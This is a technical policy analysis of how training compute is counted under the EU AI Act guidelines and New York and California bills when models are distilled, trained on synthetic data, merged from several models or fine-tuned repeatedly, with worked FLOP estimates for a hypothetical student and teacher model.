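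The clause still required a decision about whether to count the teacher's forward passes. Suppose T had trained for five times as long, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of about $105 million, which would have made it a frontier model under the bill. At the same 2024 prices, S's own training costs about $1.7 million and T's forward passes cost another $5.6 million. The bill defined compute cost as the price of the compute in "the final training run" but did not specify whether a teacher's work belongs to that run. S exceeds the $5 million minimum only if T's passes are included.

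The bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. They would have covered T's developer but not a small company that distilled T for $7 million, even though the small company's model met the definition.

The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the clause. The new definition of a frontier model refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Training a separate student does not seem to modify its teacher, so a distilled model probably has to pass 10^26 operations on its own to qualify as a frontier model. The definition leaves unclear whether the teacher's forward passes are part of the student's original training run.

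### What distillation saves

The case for counting the teacher depends partly on what the student gains from it. Busbridge and colleagues ran a large controlled study of this question, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. In one set of experiments, six teachers each taught students of many sizes. In another, the researchers kept the students' size and data fixed and varied those of the teachers. They then fitted a formula to the results:

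student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. A, B and the exponents are constants estimated from the experiments, while g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

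The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. If one developer needed twice as much compute as another to train an equally good teacher, their students would still come out the same, but counting the teachers' training would give the students different totals. When the teacher became too good for the student to imitate well, the student's loss rose, an effect known as the capacity gap. Counting the teacher's training could therefore give a worse student a higher total.

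In these results, ordinary training always gave a better student than distillation for the same total compute if the developer had to train a teacher for just one student. Distillation could take less compute if the teacher already existed or had other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. Even then, it helped only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough data and compute, ordinary training gave an equally good student, even when the teacher's compute wasn't counted.

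In the example family, the 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP for training S using T is enough for ordinary training on about 87 trillion tokens. A developer with that much good text might do better without T, but one with only 20 trillion tokens may get more out of them by distilling.

Busbridge and colleagues also estimated how a developer should divide its compute if it has to train the teacher, run the teacher's forward passes and train the student. For students of more than about 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10^25 FLOP, the best split was roughly a third each. In the example, S's training takes 6% of the full total, T's forward passes 20% and T's training 74%. Training a teacher as large as T for S alone would make little sense. A company with one most likely built it for other purposes too, which weakens the case for adding all of its training compute to S's total.

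These estimates extrapolate well beyond the experiments, whose largest models were smaller than S and trained on at most a fortieth as much text. The study also measured how well models predict web text, whereas developers now often use distillation to teach reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation for improving reasoning in its 2025 technical report on the Qwen3 models. The team started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on larger models' written answers and scored 55.0% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours.

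So distillation produced a better model with about a tenth of the chip time. But the 1,800 hours do not include training the larger Qwen3 teacher models, which had gone through reinforcement learning themselves. The distilled model benefited from that training without repeating it. Counting only the distilled model's own compute would rank it below the one trained with reinforcement learning, although it was more capable.

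The Qwen3 result shows that the student's own compute can be a poor guide to its capabilities. The scaling-law results suggest that adding the teacher's training compute is not a good correction. The developer runs the teacher's forward passes for this student, however, and their compute grows with the amount of teaching. It seems best to include the forward passes in the total, leave out the teacher's training compute, and record separately which model the student learned from.

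### When the teacher belongs to a rival

A developer can also distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers through an API, although AI companies commonly forbid this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. DeepSeek had responded to earlier suspicions in 2025, saying in material published with its *Nature* article on R1 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

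Campaigns of this size involve little compute, though the answers could still be valuable because a developer can target exactly the skills its model lacks. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they came to 32 billion tokens. A teacher of T's size would use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate them, about half a percent of S's own training compute. Counting the teacher's forward passes would therefore hardly change the student's total. Only adding the teacher's training would change it much, and the student's developer has no way to calculate that figure.

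The student's developer can count the tokens it received from the teacher but rarely knows the teacher's size, so it usually can't calculate even the compute for the forward passes that generated them. The teacher's owner knows the size but can't tell which answers a customer later used for training. To calculate the teacher's training compute, the developer would also need to know how many tokens the teacher was trained on.

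Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute behind such purchases from its market value, but the result could be far off. Suppose T's owner charges $10 per million tokens. At the 2024 prices used earlier, $10 buys about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, but generating a million tokens with T takes only 4 × 10^17. The estimate would be about 36 times too high because the price also covers idle chips, staff, profit and some of the cost of training T.

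Under the EU rules, this uncertainty will often not matter. The Commission's 30% margin on a reported total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for T to generate 1.8 trillion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $18 million, more than ten times the cost of S's own training. A developer that buys far fewer tokens can leave out the teacher's forward passes and stay within the margin.

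A developer can name the teacher models it used more easily than it can estimate their compute. If it named them, the Commission could check each teacher's status against the notifications it receives, even if the developer knew nothing about the teacher's size. A rule based on this disclosure would work much like New York's abandoned clause. But it would depend on honest answers, and a developer that had broken a rival's terms of service would have a strong reason not to answer honestly.

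## Synthetic data: counting what another model wrote

The model that writes synthetic data, called the generator, need not be a teacher. It can be smaller or weaker than the model that later trains on its output. That output is ordinary text, which a developer can store, sell, publish or mix with other text until its origin is no longer known. By contrast, a teacher's output probabilities, or the attempts a model makes during its own reinforcement learning, are much more closely tied to one training run.

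### From web page to training text

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrite documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They used a separate instruction for each of four formats: a mathematical word problem with a step-by-step solution, a table with a question about it, a list of frequently asked questions, and a tutorial. SmolLM2 wrote 1.35 billion texts totaling 486 billion tokens, which the researchers published as the FinePhrase dataset.

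Many developers filter the output before using it. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model from late 2025, NVIDIA had another model translate foreign web pages into English. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a set of classifiers scored the translations and that NVIDIA kept only those with high or medium-high scores. It then had the generator rewrite the best ones to produce more text. After training had begun, NVIDIA found that the classifiers had mistakenly given high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations.

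Finally, the developer mixes the synthetic text with text from other sources. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on half synthetic and half web text did better than models trained on synthetic text alone, with all four of the instructions given to the generator. The developer can reuse the dataset for the next model.

### An estimate for a real model

NVIDIA disclosed enough about Nemotron 3 Nano for a rough estimate of the generation compute. The generator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA used five different instructions to rewrite web documents of medium-high quality, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Writing them took about

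2 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The generator also had to read the original documents, which can take more compute than writing the new ones. In a rewriting experiment in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the new versions 708. At that ratio, NVIDIA's generator would have read 3.7 trillion tokens, bringing the total compute for reading and writing to about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nemotron 3 Nano also has about 3 billion active parameters, so training it once on the 2.1 trillion new tokens would take 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about as much as generating them.

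Estimating compute from hardware is harder for generation than for training. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 H100-hours for FinePhrase. At 50% utilisation, which the European Commission assumed in its training example, this would be 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The parameter formula gives only 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP for writing the text. Reading the source documents would raise the total to only 7.4 × 10^21, even if they averaged 1,243 tokens. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, because a model writes tokens one at a time. A developer that applies its usual training utilisation to generation could therefore overestimate the compute several times over.

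### Why the same sentence can cost a hundred times as much

In rejection sampling, the generator writes several candidates and the developer keeps only those that pass a test. The test may be a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a high score from another model. If the generator, with N_G parameters, writes k candidates of similar length for each one the developer keeps, then

generation compute per kept token = k × 2 × N_G

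Suppose that T wrote 2 trillion of S's 20 trillion training tokens. S's own training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in every case, but the compute for generation depends on k:

| Candidates per kept text | FLOP per kept token | FLOP for 2 trillion kept tokens | S's total with generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^25 | 8.24 × 10^25 |

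The kept text could be identical in all three rows. The number of candidates depends on how hard the task is and how strict the filter is. If T solves half the problems in a set, it needs an average of two attempts per correct solution, but if it solves one in a hundred, it needs a hundred.

The compute per kept token also depends on the generator, and a smaller generator doesn't always use less. A model of S's size uses a tenth of T's compute per token. But if it solves a problem in only 2% of attempts and T solves it in half, the smaller model needs 50 attempts on average instead of two, and each kept token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^11. Erben and colleagues conclude from such variation that there is no consistent amount of compute per sample.

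Using more compute to generate data doesn't reliably make the data better, either. Niklaus and colleagues checked 1,000 word problems from SmolLM2 and found complete solutions in 68%, compared with 100% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size. SmolLM2's texts nevertheless made better training data, apparently because they were more varied. Keeping only the texts with complete solutions would have raised the generation compute per kept text by almost half and might not have improved the dataset.

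They also compared generators of different sizes from Google's Gemma 3 family. Models trained on word problems from the 1-billion-parameter generator scored 15.3 on average across 12 tests, compared with 14.8 for the 27-billion-parameter generator. The larger generator used about 27 times as much compute per token without improving the scores. The largest models they trained on such data had only 6.2 billion parameters. The source documents also supplied most of the facts, and a stronger generator probably helps more when it has to solve problems itself.

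### What the rules count

In the middle row of the table, the developer kept one candidate in ten. T generated 20 trillion tokens, and S trained on 2 trillion of them.

| Rule | Generation compute counted | S's total |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, data kept private | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Only the kept text counts | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| European Commission, data published | 0 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
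| Erben and colleagues | 0 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The highest total is the same as when S learned from T's full probabilities, because T again processes 20 trillion tokens. With nine candidates per kept text instead of ten, S would be below the EU threshold.

Counting the discarded samples, as the European Commission does, makes sense if the developer compares the candidates and picks the best. But the Commission also exempts experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", and these can be hard to distinguish from discarded samples. Suppose T wrote the 20 trillion tokens in ten batches, each with a different instruction, and the developer kept only the best batch. The developer could describe the other nine as failed experiments and report 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had instead kept the best tenth of every batch, it would have to report 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP for the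 same number of operations.

Grading the candidates also takes compute. If T processes every candidate again to grade it, that adds another 8 × 10^24 FLOP and raises S's total to 1.84 × 10^25. The Commission exempts the *training* of reward models, which grade other models' output, but does not mention running them. The grading probably counts under its general rule, since it helps improve the training data. Grading with a small classifier instead would take far less compute.

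Erben and colleagues divide the compute for synthetic data into three parts: training the generator, running it, and training the new model on its output. They would count only the third, despite the wording of recital 111. Text written by people involves only the third, and they would treat synthetic text the same way because it is just as reusable. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them.

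Their rule is much easier to apply, but it can miss important gains. Erben and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues, where fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. The fine-tuning took about 2% as much compute as the model's original training, so a count that leaves out the generator would barely differ between the two versions. The Commission's count would at least include the compute used to produce the data, although, as the Gemma comparison showed, the amount of that compute is a poor guide to the data's quality.

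### Can developers trace the data?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that developers cannot connect the compute used to generate synthetic data to the final training data. The register's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), identifies the sender as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary. The company sent the paper to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025, less than a month before the Commission published its guidelines.

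Microsoft asked to have the requirement to track this compute removed. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final mixture, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the parts that do. Microsoft had a stake in the requirement, since its Phi-4 is among the models that Niklaus and colleagues list as having trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

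In the same paper, Microsoft had asked the Commission to let companies rely on robust estimation methods. The Commission kept the requirement, but its 30% margin applies here too, as long as providers document their assumptions. For S, a reported total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is accurate enough if T generated between about 6.1 and 13.9 candidates for each kept text. To make this estimate, the developer needs T's size and a rough count of the tokens T generated, but not a record of every rejected sentence.

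The rule on discarded samples also removes much of the need for tracing. If the developer generated a dataset for one model, it counts the whole generation run, so it doesn't need to trace which samples survived the filters. Microsoft's objection is stronger for a company that generates data continuously, stores it in a shared collection and uses it for many models. An old dataset may contain text from several generators, and later filters may have removed some of it.

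Even then, a developer can often estimate the share it used. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, from which Trinity Large trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. Preparing the data included generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If all of them went into the mixture, Trinity Large trained on roughly 6.8 trillion. Whether to count the remaining 1.2 trillion is less clear. Nobody rejected them for poor quality, and they did not help anyone choose the others, so the Commission's reason for counting discarded samples doesn't really apply. A developer could reasonably count them toward the next model that uses them instead.

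A log of the generator's name, the tokens it wrote and the tokens each model trained on would cover most of these cases. Regulators could then calculate any of the totals in the table and change the convention later without asking developers to reconstruct old datasets. Developers would have to start the log when they generate the data, because they can't tell from the text how many versions were rejected before it.

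### Publishing the data first

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be "indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This exemption seems unavoidable. The web now contains a lot of text written by models, and a developer that collects web pages cannot know which ones came from a model, let alone how large the model was or how many drafts its user threw away.

But it also covers datasets that their makers describe as synthetic. NVIDIA has published much of its training data, including the collection with the 2.1 trillion rewritten tokens. So even NVIDIA, which knows exactly how it made those tokens, need not count the 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP estimated above. This makes no practical difference for Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters and would have to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

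Other developers already rely heavily on these datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens came from NVIDIA's public collection, which contains both ordinary and synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists some of the same datasets. It describes two training passes through 564 billion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic code data and 500 billion tokens of synthetic question-and-answer pairs. NVIDIA generated the synthetic text only once, so without the exemption the same operations would count towards several models.

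The exemption gives a developer near the threshold an incentive to publish its synthetic data. If S's developer publishes the 2 trillion tokens that T wrote, S's total drops from 1.04 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, although neither S nor its training has changed. The developer would probably not have to publish the 18 trillion rejected tokens, because the duty to count discarded samples applies when the data used for training is not public. The guidelines set no minimum period between publishing a dataset and training on it.

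If the developer publishes the data, competitors could download it for free, although the compute to generate it cost about $5.6 million at the 2024 prices used earlier. The text might also help them imitate T. Some developers would accept that to avoid the duties for systemic-risk models, but the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. Publication would also benefit the public, because outside researchers could inspect a tenth of S's training data.

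No developer is known to have published data for this reason, but the Commission could close the gap by limiting the exemption to data that someone else made. A developer would then count any synthetic data that it generated or commissioned, even if it had published the data. This fits the stated reason for the exemption, since a developer can distinguish its own data from the rest of the web. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule for recently released resources is a milder version of the same idea. It would spare developers from searching old records, but a developer could avoid counting its data by waiting six months after publishing it.

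### Data from an outside provider

A developer can also pay another company to generate its data. Arcee AI, which developed Trinity Large, got its pre-training data from DatologyAI, which specialises in preparing such data. DatologyAI selected good documents and rewrote them in several ways, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. It built on a method it had described in *BeyondWeb* (2025).

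Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate private data counts towards the total of the model that trains on it, no matter who ran the generator. Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Sirovatka and colleagues do not name the generator in their account of the data, so the possible totals differ widely. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters, like the one behind FinePhrase, would have used 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, or 2% of Trinity Large's own pre-training compute. One with 70 billion parameters would have used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 84%. Both figures leave out the compute used to write rejected texts and read source documents. Trinity Large would probably stay below the EU threshold in any case, but a model a few times larger might not.

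Erben and colleagues warn against treating data that a company generates itself differently from data that it buys. Their own rule avoids the problem by counting neither. The Commission's rule also formally treats the two alike, but a company that generates its own data can consult its records, while a buyer depends on what the seller tells it. The seller may regard its choice of generator and its rejection rate as trade secrets. If it used closed models through an API, it may not know the full amount of compute used to generate the data. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed.

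Buyers could ask for the figures in their contracts. A seller that doesn't want to reveal its generator could give the total FLOP, including the FLOP used for rejected texts, without showing the calculation. If it sells the same private dataset to five developers, each developer would have to count the full amount, as if it had generated the data alone, because the Commission has no rule for dividing the compute among buyers.

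## Merged models and reused weights: adding without counting twice

There is a stronger case for counting the compute behind reused weights than the compute used to train a teacher or a data generator. Copied weights take effect immediately, while a model has to train on synthetic text before the text affects it. But the models a developer combines often share most of their training, so adding up their totals counts the shared part several times.

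### How developers combine weights

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as a step that involves no additional training. In the simplest case, all the merged weights come from one training run. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The weights fluctuate because each training step adjusts them using a small sample of the data. Averaging several late checkpoints smooths out some of this noise.

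A developer can also average the weights of models that started from the same base but were then trained on different data, such as one trained on code and another on mathematics. Researchers often call the result a model soup.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that training made. A specialist's task vector is the list of differences between its weights and those of the base model. The developer adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ and adds the result to the base:

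merged weights = base weights + λ × Σ (specialist's weights − base weights)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the code specialist and 0.48 in the mathematics specialist. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, so λ = 1 gives 0.54, while λ = 0.5 gives 0.52, the plain average. Because the two changes partly cancel, the merged model may lose some of what each specialist learned. The TIES-Merging method is designed to limit this loss. It sets the smallest changes to zero and then, for each weight, averages only the changes in the dominant direction. Here it would keep +0.06 and drop −0.02.

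This arithmetic usually requires a shared base model, because two networks trained separately from scratch can store the same ability in different weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which simply blending such networks could ruin their accuracy.

A developer can also build a larger model from existing weights. To turn S into a mixture-of-experts model, the developer might make eight copies of some of its layers and add a router, a small component that selects which copies process each token. The copies are identical at first, so the model needs more training before they specialise. The developer could also combine parts from several models.

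Merging itself takes almost no compute. Combining two specialists made from S by task arithmetic takes about five operations per parameter. For 20 billion parameters, that is about 10^11 FLOP, as much as S uses to generate two or three tokens. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged five models of 4 billion parameters this way in 0.62 minutes. Copying weights into a larger model takes no arithmetic, though the training that follows can take a lot of compute.

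Finding a good merge takes more work. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a company report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, says that merging takes little compute but evaluation takes a lot, because the developers had to test each candidate and tracked 500 measures. If S's developer tested 200 candidates and each generated 500 million tokens, the tests would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of S's training compute. The tests might not qualify for the European Commission's exemption for purely diagnostic evaluations, since they help choose the final weights.

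### Three ways to add up the training

Suppose S's developer trains two specialists from S, each on another 3.3 trillion tokens. The extra training takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP per specialist and brings each one's total to 2.8 × 10^24. The developer then averages their weights.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Merged model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum every constituent | 2.8 + 2.8 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
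| Count the shared base once and add what is unique | 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Take the largest constituent | 2.8 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The sum includes S's training twice, although the developer performed it only once. The unique count, 3.2 × 10^24, is the number of training operations the developer's chips performed. Training a single copy of S on both specialists' data would take the same number of operations.

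The totals move further apart as the number of specialists grows. With ten specialists, the sum is 2.8 × 10^25 and the unique count is 6.4 × 10^24. The sum passes the EU threshold at four specialists, and the unique count passes it at twenty. The largest constituent stays at 2.8 × 10^24 regardless of the number of specialists.

The sum makes little sense for checkpoint averaging. If the developer averages the last ten checkpoints of S, taken 100 billion tokens apart, the sum is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the other two rules give 2.4 × 10^24. Repeated merging inflates the sum even more. Cohere trained six specialists from one model, merged them, trained six more from the result and merged those too. If S were the base, the sum would count its original training 36 times, for 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, before adding the specialists' own training.

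### What the rules count

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that merges weights, averages them or starts from existing ones must include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". The guidelines do not explain how to treat a shared base, but counting its compute once is the most natural reading. The AI Act's threshold concerns the cumulative compute used to train a model, and the developer used S's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP only once. Counting only the largest constituent's compute would leave out training that helped produce the merged weights. The example model's total is therefore probably 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

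Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project used, so they would get the same figure if one developer did all the training. If S were another company's free open model, they would exempt it and count only the specialists' 8 × 10^23. California's definition refers to a single original training run plus later modifications. That fits specialists with a common base, but it is unclear how the definition applies to a model built from several original runs.

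Erben and colleagues also recommend the unique count for merges. But for models that start from existing weights, including mixture-of-experts models assembled from other models, they recommend taking the largest constituent. They give the example of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer joins into one. The unique count then depends on how much training the ten models share:

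| Aggregation rule | Ten models with no shared training | Ten models with a shared base of 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sum every constituent | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Count the shared base once | 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Take the largest constituent | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Under the largest-constituent rule, the joined model would be exactly at the EU threshold, and any joint training afterwards would put it just above. With slightly smaller models, it would stay below. For example, if a developer joined ten unrelated models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train them together, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the count would omit 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier training. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could allow developers to hide compute in this way. They had seen no evidence that the practice would become common, but they suggest that regulators revisit the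 option of adding up the constituents' compute if it does.

They argue that the rule is practical and that a joined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. Yet they would add the two compute totals when a developer fuses a language model with a separately trained image model. The image model arguably contributes something the language model lacks, but so does a chemistry model when the other nine were trained only on law and code.

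### Models that stay separate

In an ensemble, the models keep their own weights. A router may send each question to the most suitable model, or all the models may answer and a filter picks the best response. Erben and colleagues would not combine the models' compute, because their test depends on updates to a model's weights and building an ensemble doesn't update any. They also argue that an ensemble rarely has abilities that all its members lack, so if no member has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble probably won't either.

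If the two specialists made from S stayed separate behind a router, there would be two models of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP each and no model of 3.2 × 10^24. The ensemble might still be more useful than the merge, because each specialist keeps everything it learned. This is the best argument for counting only the largest constituent's compute in a mixture-of-experts model, which also routes text among its parts. Under that rule, the developer would have no reason to keep models apart just to get a lower count. But the parts of a mixture-of-experts model usually train together after they are joined and can adapt to each other, whereas the members of an ensemble do not change.

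### What merging gains

Cohere built a commercial model by merging six specialist models, which covered code, mathematics, safety, multilingual text, long documents and answering questions from retrieved sources. The merged model scored on average only 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code. A small amount of further training raised many scores to the specialists' level or above. Cohere used simple weighted averages because it found no significant benefit from more complex methods. It also trained each specialist on some data from the other subjects to keep them compatible, so models from unrelated developers might not merge as well.

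Yadav and colleagues ran 384 controlled merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, which had 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. They merged two to eight specialists at a time and compared the result with each specialist on its own task. With 8-billion-parameter specialists built on the plain base model, a merge of two reached 66% of the specialists' performance and a merge of eight reached 39%. When the specialists started from a version already trained to follow instructions, the figures were 91% and 86%. That instruction training probably took little compute compared with pre-training, so merges with similar total training compute can differ greatly in quality.

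Larger models generally merged better. On tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, merges of more than six instruction-tuned specialists could outperform a single model trained on all eight kinds of task when the models had at least 24 billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues tested specialists in mathematics, code, science, following instructions and using software tools. The table gives average scores on their eight tests. The figures for the best single specialist were calculated from their detailed results.

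| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 40.7 | 47.5 |
| One model trained on a mixture of the five kinds of data | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| Best merge without further training | 51.8 | 57.9 |
| Each specialist on its own subject | 58.7 | 60.0 |

The best merges scored well above any single specialist, so counting only the largest constituent understates what merging added. They still scored below the bottom row, which is also what an ensemble would score if its router always picked the right specialist. The model trained on mixed data is a useful comparison for the unique count because it used roughly the same kind of compute in one run. It scored lower than the best merges, but it trained on only 70% of the data and was meant mainly as a starting point for distillation.

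The averages don't show that merging lost almost all of the tool-use specialist's skill. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, that specialist scored 66.0 on the tool-use test, the other specialists scored about 30, and the merge with the best average scored only 31.1. The unique count still includes all of the tool-use specialist's training. Distilling the specialists into one model preserved the skill, with a score of 66.1, but took about ten hours of training. Merging also worked much less well for specialists built on Llama-3.2-3B, where even the method with the best average retained only 57% of the specialists' performance.

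Other experiments found that adding compute to a merge has limited benefits. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging about 60% of a pool of nine specialists gave more than 90% of the improvement from merging all nine. In the language experiments of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training specialists for eight times as many steps raised their own average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4%. All three aggregation rules would give the less accurate merges a higher compute total.

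### Which total fits best

The unique count is the best overall guide to a merged model's quality, though no rule predicts the quality of a particular merge. Merged models often have a wider range of abilities than their best constituent, and some perform about as well as a model trained on all the data in one run. The unique count is somewhat too high when the specialist models overlap or interfere with each other. The sum is much further off because simple merging works best when the models share a base, and the sum then counts the base's training once for each model.

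For the two specialists made from S, the unique count is 14% above the largest constituent, well within the Commission's 30% error margin. The choice between the two counts matters more when the separate training is large compared with the base. Suppose a developer trains a base with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, trains five parallel branches from it with 4 × 10^24 each, and merges them. The unique count is 2.4 × 10^25, but the largest constituent is 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches is already standard at some companies, so a developer wouldn't need an unusual method to exploit the lower count.

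The evidence is weaker for joining ten separately pre-trained models, since all these experiments merged specialist models built from the same base model. Joining ten models trained on much the same web text would probably improve them far less than a 10^26 FLOP run would improve one model. Even so, counting every operation once seems the safer rule, because too low a total could keep a model from being examined, whereas a provider with too high a total can still try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

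## Repeated fine-tuning and models that change hands

A developer can also train a single model's weights further, many times over. Adding up the operations is simple if the records exist, but deciding when the result has become a new model, and which company is then responsible for it, is harder. In the EU, the answer depends on who does the training. The original developer can keep training a model for years without creating a new one, but another developer can create one with a single training run if it uses enough compute.

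### When the original developer keeps training

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model. So the provider keeps one set of technical documentation up to date instead of starting again with each version. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep reassessing that risk, with more thorough checks before important decisions.

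Compute also accumulates across updates. Suppose S's developer releases an update every three months, each using 8 × 10^23 FLOP. S starts at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the tenth update, two and a half years after the first release, brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the threshold.

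The Commission's approach is at least compatible with recital 111, which refers to computation used "prior to deployment", because the developer trains each update before deploying it. A provider might still object that this phrase limits the count to computation used before the first release.

The lifecycle view works less well when a model branches. If S's developer trains 20 separate specialist models from S, each with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, they all belong to S's lifecycle. The lifecycle total is then 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, although no released set of weights has had more than 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The Commission does not explain how to count branches that the developer never merges. Counting each branch separately, together with the training of S itself, seems more sensible, because a model specialized in law gains nothing from the training of one specialized in chemistry.

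California's definition also adds the compute from later training to that of the original run, as Orrick notes, but the state requires new reports more often. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer in California may therefore have to report several times on what the Commission would consider one model.

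**Continued pre-training.** Developers sometimes train a finished model on trillions more tokens of text, with the same objective as in pre-training. If S's developer trains S on another 20 trillion tokens, it could call this further development of S or a second large pre-training run that starts a new model. The compute total is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP either way, because the Commission also counts the training behind reused weights, but the choice affects how many models the developer has to document.

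Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates, particularly to OpenAI's models, make it increasingly difficult to tell new models from modified versions. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating developers or whole model families. They note that closely related models often, but not always, behave alike, so testing each separately may be wasteful. They leave the details to others.

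### The one-third rule for outsiders

Recital 97 of the AI Act allows that someone may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how much change this takes. The Commission's answer is that a downstream modifier, meaning a company or person other than the original developer who trains a model further, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses compute:

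training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The limit for S is 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | Limit if its training compute is known | Fallback limit |
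|---|---|---|
| S | 8 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| T | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

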